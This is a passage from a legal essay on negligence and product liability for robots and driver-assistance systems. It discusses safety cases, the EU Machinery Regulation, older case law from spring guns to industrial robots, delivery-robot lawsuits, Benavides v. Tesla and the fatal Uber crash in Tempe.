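A company can set out that explanation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600 and the UN regulation on automated driving systems both require one. Under UL 4600, the company has to state its safety claims, support each one, and check in service that they remain true, but the standard does not prescribe a top speed or a maximum force.

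An invented safety case for the delivery robot might look like this:

- **Claim:** the robot can safely pass a bus stop at 1.5 m/s.
- **Argument:** it detects anyone in its path from at least 1.5 m away and can stop within 1.15 m.
- **Evidence:** detection tests with child-sized dummies, and braking tests on dry paving.
- **Assumption:** the pavement is never slippery.

If the robot hits a child on a dry day, the document helps the company by showing what the company knew and tested before the accident, which makes it harder for a jury to judge the company in hindsight. But the claim covers only people already in the robot's path, so the child's lawyer could ask why the company had not tested for children who run out from behind a shelter.

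If the accident happens on wet leaves, the same document supports the child's claim. With half its braking, the robot needs 1.83 m to stop, so detecting someone at 1.5 m is too late. The document shows that the company relied on an assumption that anyone who walks outside in November could have told it was wrong. The company's position is worse if its logs already showed robots sliding. A safety case may also list the precautions the company rejected and what they would have cost, which gives a jury most of what it needs to apply the Hand formula.

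Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Leaving a known danger out of a safety case is a poor defence, because an engineer's emails may reveal it anyway. American evidence law removes one reason for silence, since Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a precaution a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. The rule does not protect a company that identifies a danger after one accident and does nothing before the next.

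### Monitoring, emergency stops and patches

Some scholars would give compliance more legal effect. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, doubts that courts can set the right level of care for robots whose behaviour even their designers cannot foresee. The article proposes three fixed duties:

- to monitor robots for unusual behaviour and warn people it may endanger;
- to build in an emergency stop;
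- to support and patch robots after sale.

A company that failed in one of these duties would be presumed negligent. If it met them all, it would be immune from product liability, but an injured person could still win by proving negligence, which is why Rachum-Twaig calls this a quasi-safe harbour.

The presumption would help bystanders, because it is much easier to prove that a company never installed a patch than to find a flaw in a neural network. A court should still require a link between the failure and the injury. For example, a missing patch for the robot's speaker should not count against the company if the injury happened because the brakes failed.

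The immunity would hurt bystanders. In the Law Commission's example of a domestic robot that injures an infant, the makers may well have monitored and patched the robot and fitted a stop button, so the infant's best claim might be that it was defective. The immunity would bar that claim. Rachum-Twaig argues that strict liability gives designers little useful incentive if they cannot predict the robot's behaviour. That may be true of some failures, but it does not justify making the infant bear the loss.

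The duties also protect buyers better than bystanders. A company can email its customers about a fault, but not everyone who might walk past the robot. A pedestrian is unlikely to find the stop button in time, and pressing it could make matters worse because, as ISO notes, a robot that balances may become unstable without power. Rachum-Twaig accepts that a careless shutdown can be negligent. For a humanoid, the duty should be to reach a stable position, such as kneeling, before the power goes off.

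Critics could also object that fixed duties keep the level of care from rising. If the law had given tug owners a safe harbour for carrying a transmitter, they would have had less reason to buy a receiver. Rachum-Twaig's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a court hearing a negligence claim could still require more than the three duties. But the immunity from product claims would continue even after the duties became outdated.

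Ingold proposes a similar bargain, in which companies that comply with safety frameworks would be liable only for negligence and those that do not would be strictly liable. The requirements would be stricter for more dangerous robots, rising from delivery robots to home robots with arms to humanoids that care for people. Ingold concedes that this works only if somebody defines compliance for each level, and nobody has done so for home humanoids. Until then, legislators would do better to adopt the presumption without the immunity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, takes roughly this approach. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, but compliance does not give the maker general immunity.

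### The EU Machinery Regulation

One source of mandatory requirements is the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers many robots but not driverless cars, which come under separate vehicle rules. It includes duties close to those on Rachum-Twaig's list:

- Machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
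- Mobile machinery that drives itself must generally either work in a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, and a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- An independent body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning.

A maker might argue that a neural network does not evolve by itself if it changes only when engineers send an update. Under separate rules in the Regulation, anyone who updates a machine's software in a way the maker did not plan, and creates a danger that calls for new protective measures, can take on the maker's obligations.

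A maker that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the Regulation if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal for that purpose. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025*, links the draft service-robot standard to the Regulation but does not mark it as cited. Even if the standard were cited, the presumption would cover only the Regulation, and a court could still find the maker negligent.

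The Regulation protects anyone in a machine's danger zone, so it covers a child at a bus stop as much as a trained worker. It also requires the company to keep a year of safety data, but the purpose is to let national authorities check compliance. To get the data, the child's family would have to ask a court to order the company to hand it over, and do so before the company deleted it.

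## How courts have judged automated machinery

A robot's logs may record exactly how it hit a child, but a court still has to decide whether anyone was careless. Judges have faced similar questions for almost two centuries, because people have long set machines to act in their absence.

### Guns that fired by themselves

In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), an English court ruled for Bird, who had been shot by a spring gun, a firearm that goes off when someone disturbs a wire. Holbrook had set the gun, without posting a warning, in a garden a mile from his home after thieves took some of the valuable tulips he grew there. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook* describes how Bird, who was 19, went in after an escaped peafowl and set off the gun, which wounded him severely above the knee. Justice Burrough said that Holbrook could not lawfully have taken even a mere trespasser into custody, and that "no man can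 do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

The Iowa Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After ten years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney fixed a shotgun to a bed, aimed it at leg height and wired it to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and when he opened the door the gun fired and destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict. Landowners may not use a mechanical device to inflict harm that they could not lawfully inflict in person, and the Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars. Iowa has since made it a crime to set a gun or trap that can seriously injure whoever springs it, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017).

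Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, connects the Katko case with security robots. If a shop's guard may not injure someone for stealing a sandwich, the shop may not program a robot to do it. The spring gun in *Bird v. Holbrook* was also dangerous because it fired at whoever touched the wire, whereas Holbrook would have seen that the plaintiff was chasing a bird. A robot that cannot reliably distinguish a thief from a customer should therefore respond in ways harmless to both, such as recording video or calling a guard.

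The spring-gun cases are less useful for judging accidents. Justice Larson, who dissented in *Katko*, would have held the Brineys liable only for negligence unless they intended to kill or seriously injure an intruder. Robot companies rarely intend to hurt anyone. In 2016, a Knightscope security robot in Palo Alto knocked down a 16-month-old child and ran over the child's foot, according to Failure First's *Sidewalk Robots vs People Who Need Sidewalks*. A negligence claim over such an accident would depend on whether the companies behind the robot had taken reasonable care.

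Children liked to play on railway turntables, and American courts came to require landowners to take reasonable care over dangerous machinery that was likely to attract children, even if the children were trespassing. A child on a public pavement does not need this rule, because they are not trespassing, but the reasoning about attraction still applies. For example, a company that gives its robot blinking eyes should expect children to walk up to it.

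### An autopilot without a lookout

On 18 July 1947, a US Army fighter flying on autopilot at 220 mph collided with a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing both people in the smaller plane, Walter Hyde and Joanne Kyle. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the army pilot said he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and never saw the other plane. At that speed, the fighter travelled more than 0.9 miles in 15 seconds. The pilot did not know about the collision until he returned to base.

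Judge Freed held that those in charge of a plane under "robot control" must still keep a constant lookout, particularly when it is crossing an established airway. Although he wrote of "the negligence of the army plane", he held the government liable because its pilot had failed to keep watch. He awarded $19,882.50 for the two deaths and the destroyed plane.

*Brouse* is more useful to bystanders than most of the older cases. The victims had no connection with the fighter and had done nothing wrong, and the claimants did not have to show that the autopilot was faulty. The same reasoning applies to a driver who relies on Tesla's Autopilot and to a remote supervisor whose job is to watch a delivery robot.

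The fighter plane case applies less directly to a robot that nobody is watching, because the pilot was the plane's only lookout, whereas a delivery robot uses sensors to detect people. If a company relies on those sensors instead of a supervisor, it should have to show that they detect people well enough. If it relies on a supervisor, it must give that person a task they can realistically do. Suppose one supervisor watches ten robots in turn for 1.5 seconds each. Each robot then goes unwatched for 13.5 seconds at a time, and at 1.5 m/s it can travel about 20 m before the supervisor looks at it again.

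### Workers hurt by industrial robots

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, went into an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). His family sued Litton, which had designed and built the system. They claimed that the system had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded $10 million. Litton later settled for less, without admitting negligence.

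Litton then tried to recover the settlement money from Ford, arguing that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989). Workers' compensation law protects employers from most lawsuits over injuries to their staff, and Ford had not expressly promised to cover Litton's losses. Litton had to pay the settlement even if Ford had been careless too. A bystander is not the operator's employee, so a child hit by a delivery robot can sue both the operator and the maker.

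Robot makers won two later cases. Michael Payne operated a robot at an Arkansas factory that made aluminium car wheels. In 1994, a co-worker found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel, and he died two days later. Nobody saw the accident. His employer's report found that he had not locked the robot out before going in, and that he was running it at full test speed although the safety guidelines required 25% speed.

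In *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997), Payne's estate had little evidence against ABB, the robot's maker. It relied on ABB's admissions, including that programming errors can cause unexpected movements and that the robot had no sensor to detect people. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that showing a possible cause did not prove what had happened, and that the robot was not defective merely because a sensor might have prevented the accident. The estate would have had a stronger case with an expert witness or evidence that similar robots commonly had the sensor. Someone hit by a delivery robot that could not detect people would easily find such evidence, because detecting people is a basic requirement for a machine on a pavement.

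In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), a New York appeals court dismissed the claims against the maker of a loading machine at a General Motors plant. The machine's gripper arms had hit Thomas Jones, a tool setter, and caused serious head injuries. The machine originally stood behind a fence with interlocked gates that kept people out while it was running, but GM had later added a sliding gate with no interlock. The court held that the maker was not liable because the system had been safe until GM changed it, and that nobody has a duty to warn users of an open and obvious danger.

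The court also cleared suppliers of non-defective components. The developer of an AI model might try to rely on that ruling after a delivery robot hits a child. The ruling would not help if the accident happened because the model failed to recognise the child, since the claimant would argue that the model itself was defective.

The litigation over Wanda Holbrook's death centered on a worker's shortcut. Holbrook maintained robots at a Michigan car-parts factory, on an assembly line divided into zones, where opening the door to one zone shut down only that zone. In July 2015, she apparently entered through one door to free a stuck robot, then climbed over a lowered wall into the next zone, which was still running. A robot from a third zone brought in a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line had new programming that shut down every zone when anyone opened a door.

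Her husband sued several companies. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Prodomax, which had designed and built the line, argued that it could not have foreseen such misuse. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Judge Jarbou rejected that defence because Prodomax had installed the walls partly to stop people from climbing between zones. She let the product liability claims continue but left open whether the line was already as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. She dismissed the separate negligence claim because she considered the software part of a product, which meant that Michigan's product liability statute governed the dispute.

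The ruling on foreseeability matters for robot companies. If a company's engineers list "child runs out from behind a shelter" as a hazard, its lawyers will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it.

Most of the arguments that helped factory defendants are weaker against bystanders:

| Argument | In the factory cases | Against a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The machine had guards | Jones's machine originally had a fence and interlocked gates | A delivery robot has no fence, so its speed, sensors and brakes must protect people |
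| The worker broke the rules | Payne ran the robot at full speed, so a flaw in its slow-speed mode was irrelevant | Pedestrians have no safety training or operating procedures, though their carelessness can reduce their damages |
| The employer changed the machine | GM added a gate without an interlock | The change may excuse the maker, but the bystander can sue the operator that made it |
| The danger was obvious | Jones should have known that the moving arms were dangerous | People can see a robot without knowing when it will turn or reverse |

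A newer factory case could test some of these arguments again. A technician is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC over a 2023 accident in California, according to *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). He says a robot's arm released unexpectedly while people were taking the robot apart.

### How judges picture robots

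The factory robots in these cases followed programs that engineers had written. Judges tend to assume that all robots work this way, according to the law professor Ryan Calo. His *Robots in American Law* draws on hundreds of cases involving robots, in fields from shipwreck salvage to import tariffs. In one dispute, a court had to decide whether a salvage team "possesses" a wreck that it visits only with an unmanned submarine. Judges also use robots as a metaphor, usually an unflattering one, as when they say that a judge must not apply the law robotically.

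According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on ‘Robots In American Law’*, Calo found that judges seem to think of a robot as a machine that can act "only as exactly directed". He considers this view outdated. It was accurate enough for the autopilot in *Brouse*, which kept flying while its pilot failed to see another plane, but a neural network can make errors that nobody directed, such as mistaking a child for a reflection.

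A judge who held the older view might wrongly assume that an engineer must have given the robot a bad instruction, and blame the developer without evidence of carelessness. Or, if no bad instruction came to light, the judge might wrongly conclude that nobody was at fault, even though the company had tested the network on too few children. It is better to look at how the company trained, tested and supervised the robot, as well as at the instructions its engineers wrote.

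### Inferring carelessness from the accident

An injured pedestrian may have no way of finding out how the company did those things. The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", can help by allowing a jury to infer negligence from the accident. Courts traditionally require three things:

- accidents of this kind do not ordinarily happen without negligence;
- the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury;
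- the claimant did not cause the accident.

American claimants have often relied on the doctrine when a lift drops suddenly or an automatic door closes on someone. The court can infer negligence without evidence of which part failed, because a properly maintained lift or door should rarely injure anyone in that way. Without that inference, a claim can fail for lack of evidence about what the defendant knew. In *Estate of Reikowsky v. Covenant Med. Ctr., Inc* (2020), the Michigan Court of Appeals held that, even if a medical centre's door had malfunctioned, the claim failed because the evidence did not show that the centre had notice of any problem.

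Wanda Holbrook's husband argued that the accident itself proved a design defect, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. He also brought a separate res ipsa claim against one of the companies, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan found that it was not a viable cause of action.

The argument for applying the doctrine to robots is that bystanders, like lift passengers, are dealing with a company that controls the machine and understands it far better than they do. Payne's estate lost partly because it could not rule out other causes of the accident, and a pedestrian with no access to a robot's software would have the same difficulty.

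The main objection is that nobody yet knows how often robot accidents result from carelessness. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful operators' robots hit a person standing still once in 10 million passes, and careless operators' robots once in a million. Careless operators would then account for about a third of these collisions if they made 5% of all passes, and about 71% if they made 20%. Carelessness makes a collision ten times as likely in both cases, but the operator in a given collision was probably careless only if careless operators make 20% of passes, not 5%. Courts making this judgment have long experience of lifts but very little of delivery robots.

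Control can also be hard to establish when different companies supply the model, build the robot and run the fleet. If a court inferred negligence by all of them, a careful model developer could be held liable for harm caused by an operator's worn brakes.

A robot's logs reduce the need for inference because they can show whether it detected the person, when it braked and whether anyone was steering it. They can also help the company, for instance by showing that someone kicked the robot into the claimant. But a log showing that the robot failed to detect a child may not show why the network missed the child or whether better testing would have revealed the problem.

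A sensible compromise would be to let juries infer negligence from simple accidents, such as a robot hitting someone standing still in daylight, unless the company produces logs and test records that point to another explanation. The inference should be stronger if the company has lost or deleted the logs, and weaker if a child ran out from behind a shelter, because even a careful operator's robot might not have been able to stop.

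### Claims by people who were only passing

Bystanders are starting to raise these questions in their claims. Trudy Perez, the parking attendant who sued Starship, was 73 when the robot allegedly reversed into her in September 2023. FOX 10 Phoenix reports that she is also suing an unnamed remote operator. Arizona requires an agent to actively monitor each delivery robot and be able to control it. Perez alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her.

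The robot's log could be decisive. If the operator steered the robot backwards without looking, Perez would have an ordinary case of human carelessness, and Starship would be vicariously liable if it employed the operator. If the software reversed the robot, she could argue that the robot was defective or that the operator should have stopped it, as the pilot in *Brouse* should have kept watch. She also says that the company broke traffic laws by failing to give way to a pedestrian, which could support a claim of negligence per se.

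A cyclist is suing Avride over a collision with one of its delivery robots in Austin, Texas, on 10 September 2024. He alleges that the robot "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path" and is seeking $250,000, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride Inc Over Collision With Autonomous Robot* (2025). Avride denies the allegations and says the cyclist's own negligence was a cause of the accident, US 105 reports. Avride's defense resembles the argument about worker conduct in the factory cases, but the cyclist had no safety procedure to follow beyond the rules of the road. Under Texas law, if a jury set his damages at $250,000 and found him 20% responsible, he would receive $200,000. He would receive nothing if it found him more than 50% responsible.

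Avride's public statements may help the cyclist. A company representative said its robots are "technically not pedestrians" and have to give way to pedestrians, bicycles and cars, according to KFYO. This makes it harder for Avride to argue that the cyclist should have yielded, though it does not prove that this robot failed to give way.

Newsweek reports that another cyclist, Conor Shannon, collided with an Avride robot in a Jersey City bike lane on 22 October 2025. A witness told News 12 that the robot pulled into the street directly in front of Shannon. He has hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber, which uses Avride's robots for deliveries. His lawyer calls residents "unwitting crash test dummies", and Perez likewise alleges that Starship used her campus as a testing ground. Neither Shannon nor Perez has to prove that the companies were experimenting on the public, because the standard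 of care is no lower for a robot still in development. News 12 quotes Avride as saying that its fleet is programmed to follow traffic laws strictly, but a robot programmed that way could still fail to detect a cyclist in time.

Humanoids have injured bystanders too. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Hubei, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that another humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu. The museum's operator settled with the girl's family, so the case produced no ruling for other courts to follow. In an American or English court, the family could have made a strong negligence claim without examining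 the robot's software, because the operator could have kept spectators out of kicking range with a rope barrier.

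## How courts have judged driver assistance and driverless cars

Claims over cars have gone further in court than claims over delivery robots. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla* for a crash that killed one person standing at the roadside and badly injured another. The case concerned driver assistance, which steers or brakes while a human remains the driver and must keep watching, so Tesla could blame the driver. A company that runs driverless cars usually has no driver to blame, and the best-known claims against such companies have settled before trial.

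### Two people beside a parked car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a set of features that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic ahead. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash that followed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

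McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 mph, the car would cover that distance in about 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never braked. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert. By then the car was roughly 150 feet from the point of impact, too close for a driver to look up, react and stop in time.

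Tesla could answer some of this because the screen had displayed a warning to McGee about 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

Benavides's family and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, according to Fortune (2025). The jury heard the other two, which were for defective design and failure to warn. Both were strict product liability claims, so the claimants did not have to prove that Tesla had been careless.

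### The safeguards Tesla left out

In June 2025, Judge Bloom decided which claims and expert opinions the jury could hear, and she let the claimants argue that Autopilot was defective in three ways. The trial was the first over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025).

One concerned its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which a system is designed to work. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. McGee was on a two-lane country road with cross traffic and pedestrians, yet Tesla let him switch Autosteer on. The claimants' engineering expert, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla could easily have prevented this, because the car's navigation system could already identify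 the class of road and restrict the car's speed accordingly.

The claimants also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car measured the turning force that the driver's hands applied to the wheel. A driver who ignored three warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. But McGee could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive, and he had it working again within two and a half minutes on average. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash.

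Moore thought that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been unavailable that day or McGee would have driven more attentively to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been suspended on 25 April. Judge Bloom found that argument persuasive but ruled that an expert does not need to be certain. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension, but she used this only to assess Moore's reasoning, not as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

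The third alleged defect was that the car failed to warn McGee or brake for obstacles it had detected. Tesla said it had not designed the system to do so in those circumstances. Judge Bloom replied that this was exactly Moore's complaint.

She did exclude two of Moore's opinions. He said that Tesla trained new owners inadequately but didn't say what training they needed. He also said that releasing "beta" software created a significant risk, but didn't explain what Tesla meant by "beta" or why it made the car more dangerous. People injured by delivery robots often complain that a company is testing its machines on the public. The ruling suggests that they will do better if they name a missing safeguard and explain how it would have helped.

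### Standards, rivals and the driver's fault

Tesla argued that Moore's opinion was unreliable, citing guidance from SAE International, an engineering society that ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which under the guidance meant that the driver must watch the road and decide when to use its features. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected Tesla's argument. The same guidance said that only Level 5 systems could operate without limits on where they were used. Tesla also did not leave every decision to drivers, since its cars would not engage Autosteer with a seat belt unfastened, a door open or the headlights off.

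The claimants also had evidence that Tesla's competitors General Motors and Ford did not let their systems operate outside the conditions they could handle. Tesla replied that those systems needed stricter limits because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Judge Bloom left the jury to decide how much the difference mattered. The evidence resembled that in *The T.J. Hooper*, where only some tugs carried radios.

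After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, sent two recommendations on Level 2 systems to Tesla and five other carmakers. They were to restrict the systems to the conditions for which they were designed, and to find better ways to detect when a driver had stopped paying attention. Tesla did not respond. It says that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does regulate carmakers, later rejected the recommendations. Although they were not binding, the recommendations made it hard for Tesla to claim in 2019 that nobody had foreseen the danger.

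NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. That conclusion came with a recall several years after McGee's crash, so it is weaker evidence of what Tesla should have known in 2019.

Nobody disputed that McGee was at fault, or that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. He knew that he had to watch for stop signs. The claimants' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But Judge Bloom thought it reasonable to infer that McGee would have paid more attention if he had been steering himself. Safeguards against inattentive drivers are supposed to reduce the danger from carelessness like his, so his carelessness alone could not prove that Tesla's safeguards were good enough.

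### The verdict and the appeal

The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had to pay only its own share, which was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

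Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the injuries, that the Model S was not defective, and that the judge should not have let the jury hear evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and missing data. Electrek (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026 because the evidence supported the verdict and Tesla had raised no new arguments.

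Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Four business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the missing safeguards were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. Florida law requires a jury to judge a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product, and the groups say this jury used hindsight instead. They also argue that automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane could make cars stop for dangers that do not exist, and that nobody needs to be warned not to look for a phone while driving.

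The claimants' lawyers say McGee and Tesla shared responsibility. Their lead trial lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said McGee's fault does not discount the "integral role" of Autopilot and Tesla's claims about it, according to Electrek. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, but that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

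The punitive damages may be easier to overturn than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company that followed industry standards should not have to pay punitive damages. Tesla's supporters also cite *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times what Tesla owes in compensation. The $200 million award is more than three times Tesla's share of the $129 million in losses, but well below three times the full amount.

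Tesla's bill depends on which of these arguments succeeds:

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share, as Tesla says the Constitution requires | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
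| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has appeared since. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could introduce it again.

### What the evidence shows about reasonable care

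A strict liability verdict does not establish that Tesla was negligent. But much of the same evidence would matter in a negligence case, because it concerns what Tesla knew and what it could have done. A court using the Hand formula would consider each safeguard separately:

| Safeguard | Evidence that it was practicable in 2019 | Argument against requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Autosteer on unsuitable roads | The car could identify the type of road, and some rivals restricted their systems | McGee could have been just as distracted without Autosteer |
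| Longer suspensions for inattentive drivers | The software already counted strikeouts | A suspension might not have covered the day of the crash |
| A camera to watch the driver | General Motors already sold a system with one | It needed extra hardware that most cars lacked |
| Warning or braking for obstacles beyond the junction | The car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | False alarms could cause sudden braking and rear-end collisions |

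The case for longer suspensions is probably the strongest, because they would have needed only a software change and affected only drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Blocking Autosteer on unsuitable roads would also have been cheap to program, but it would have taken the feature away from careful drivers too. If Tesla could show that Autosteer made those drivers safer, a court would have to count that loss as part of the burden. The business groups' argument about false alarms is a good reason to be cautious about automatic braking, which could mistakenly stop a car in front of a lorry, but it is a weaker objection to a warning chime.

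The punitive damages are stronger evidence of how Tesla behaved than the finding of liability is. In Florida, a jury can award them only if it finds clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Judge Bloom had ruled before trial that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". If the Eleventh Circuit strikes out the punitive damages but upholds the rest, the remaining judgment won't establish whether Tesla was careless.

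The product claim also protected the victims indirectly. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For the failure to brake, Judge Bloom considered what "a reasonable consumer in McGee's shoes" would have expected. Benavides had not bought the car and had never seen the manual. A carmaker could do better under this test by persuading its customers to expect very little, without making bystanders any safer. In negligence, a court would consider the danger to Benavides directly. A warning on McGee's screen would count as a precaution only to the extent that drivers like him were likely to obey it, and his 23 strikeouts suggest that he was not.

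### Prosecuting the driver

Prosecutors have charged the people in these cars more readily than the companies that built them. In December 2019, Kevin Riad's Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda, died. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

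At an earlier hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel, but data from the car showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that a driver is watching the road, which was one of the complaints about Autopilot in *Benavides*.

The other well-known prosecution followed the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, but Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Marchant and Bazzi report in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that Vasquez was watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide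 in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The criminal courts had good reason to hold Riad and Vasquez to their duty to watch the road. But a conviction does not show that the company took reasonable care, since the person at the wheel and the company can both be careless. The *Benavides* jury could divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla, whereas the judges who sentenced Riad and Vasquez each had only one defendant.

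### Whether a human would have stopped in Tempe

Marchant and Bazzi thought in 2020 that a human driver would probably not have seen Herzberg in time. If so, holding Uber liable would have required more of its car than of a person, which might discourage companies from introducing cars that are safer overall.

The NTSB, however, found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Tempe police had also concluded that the crash was avoidable. Uber's conduct therefore looks careless even by the standard of a careful human, regardless of the car's ability to see in the dark.

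The car's failures were worse. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 110 m away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched several times. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, though a company that tests cars on city streets should expect people to cross elsewhere.

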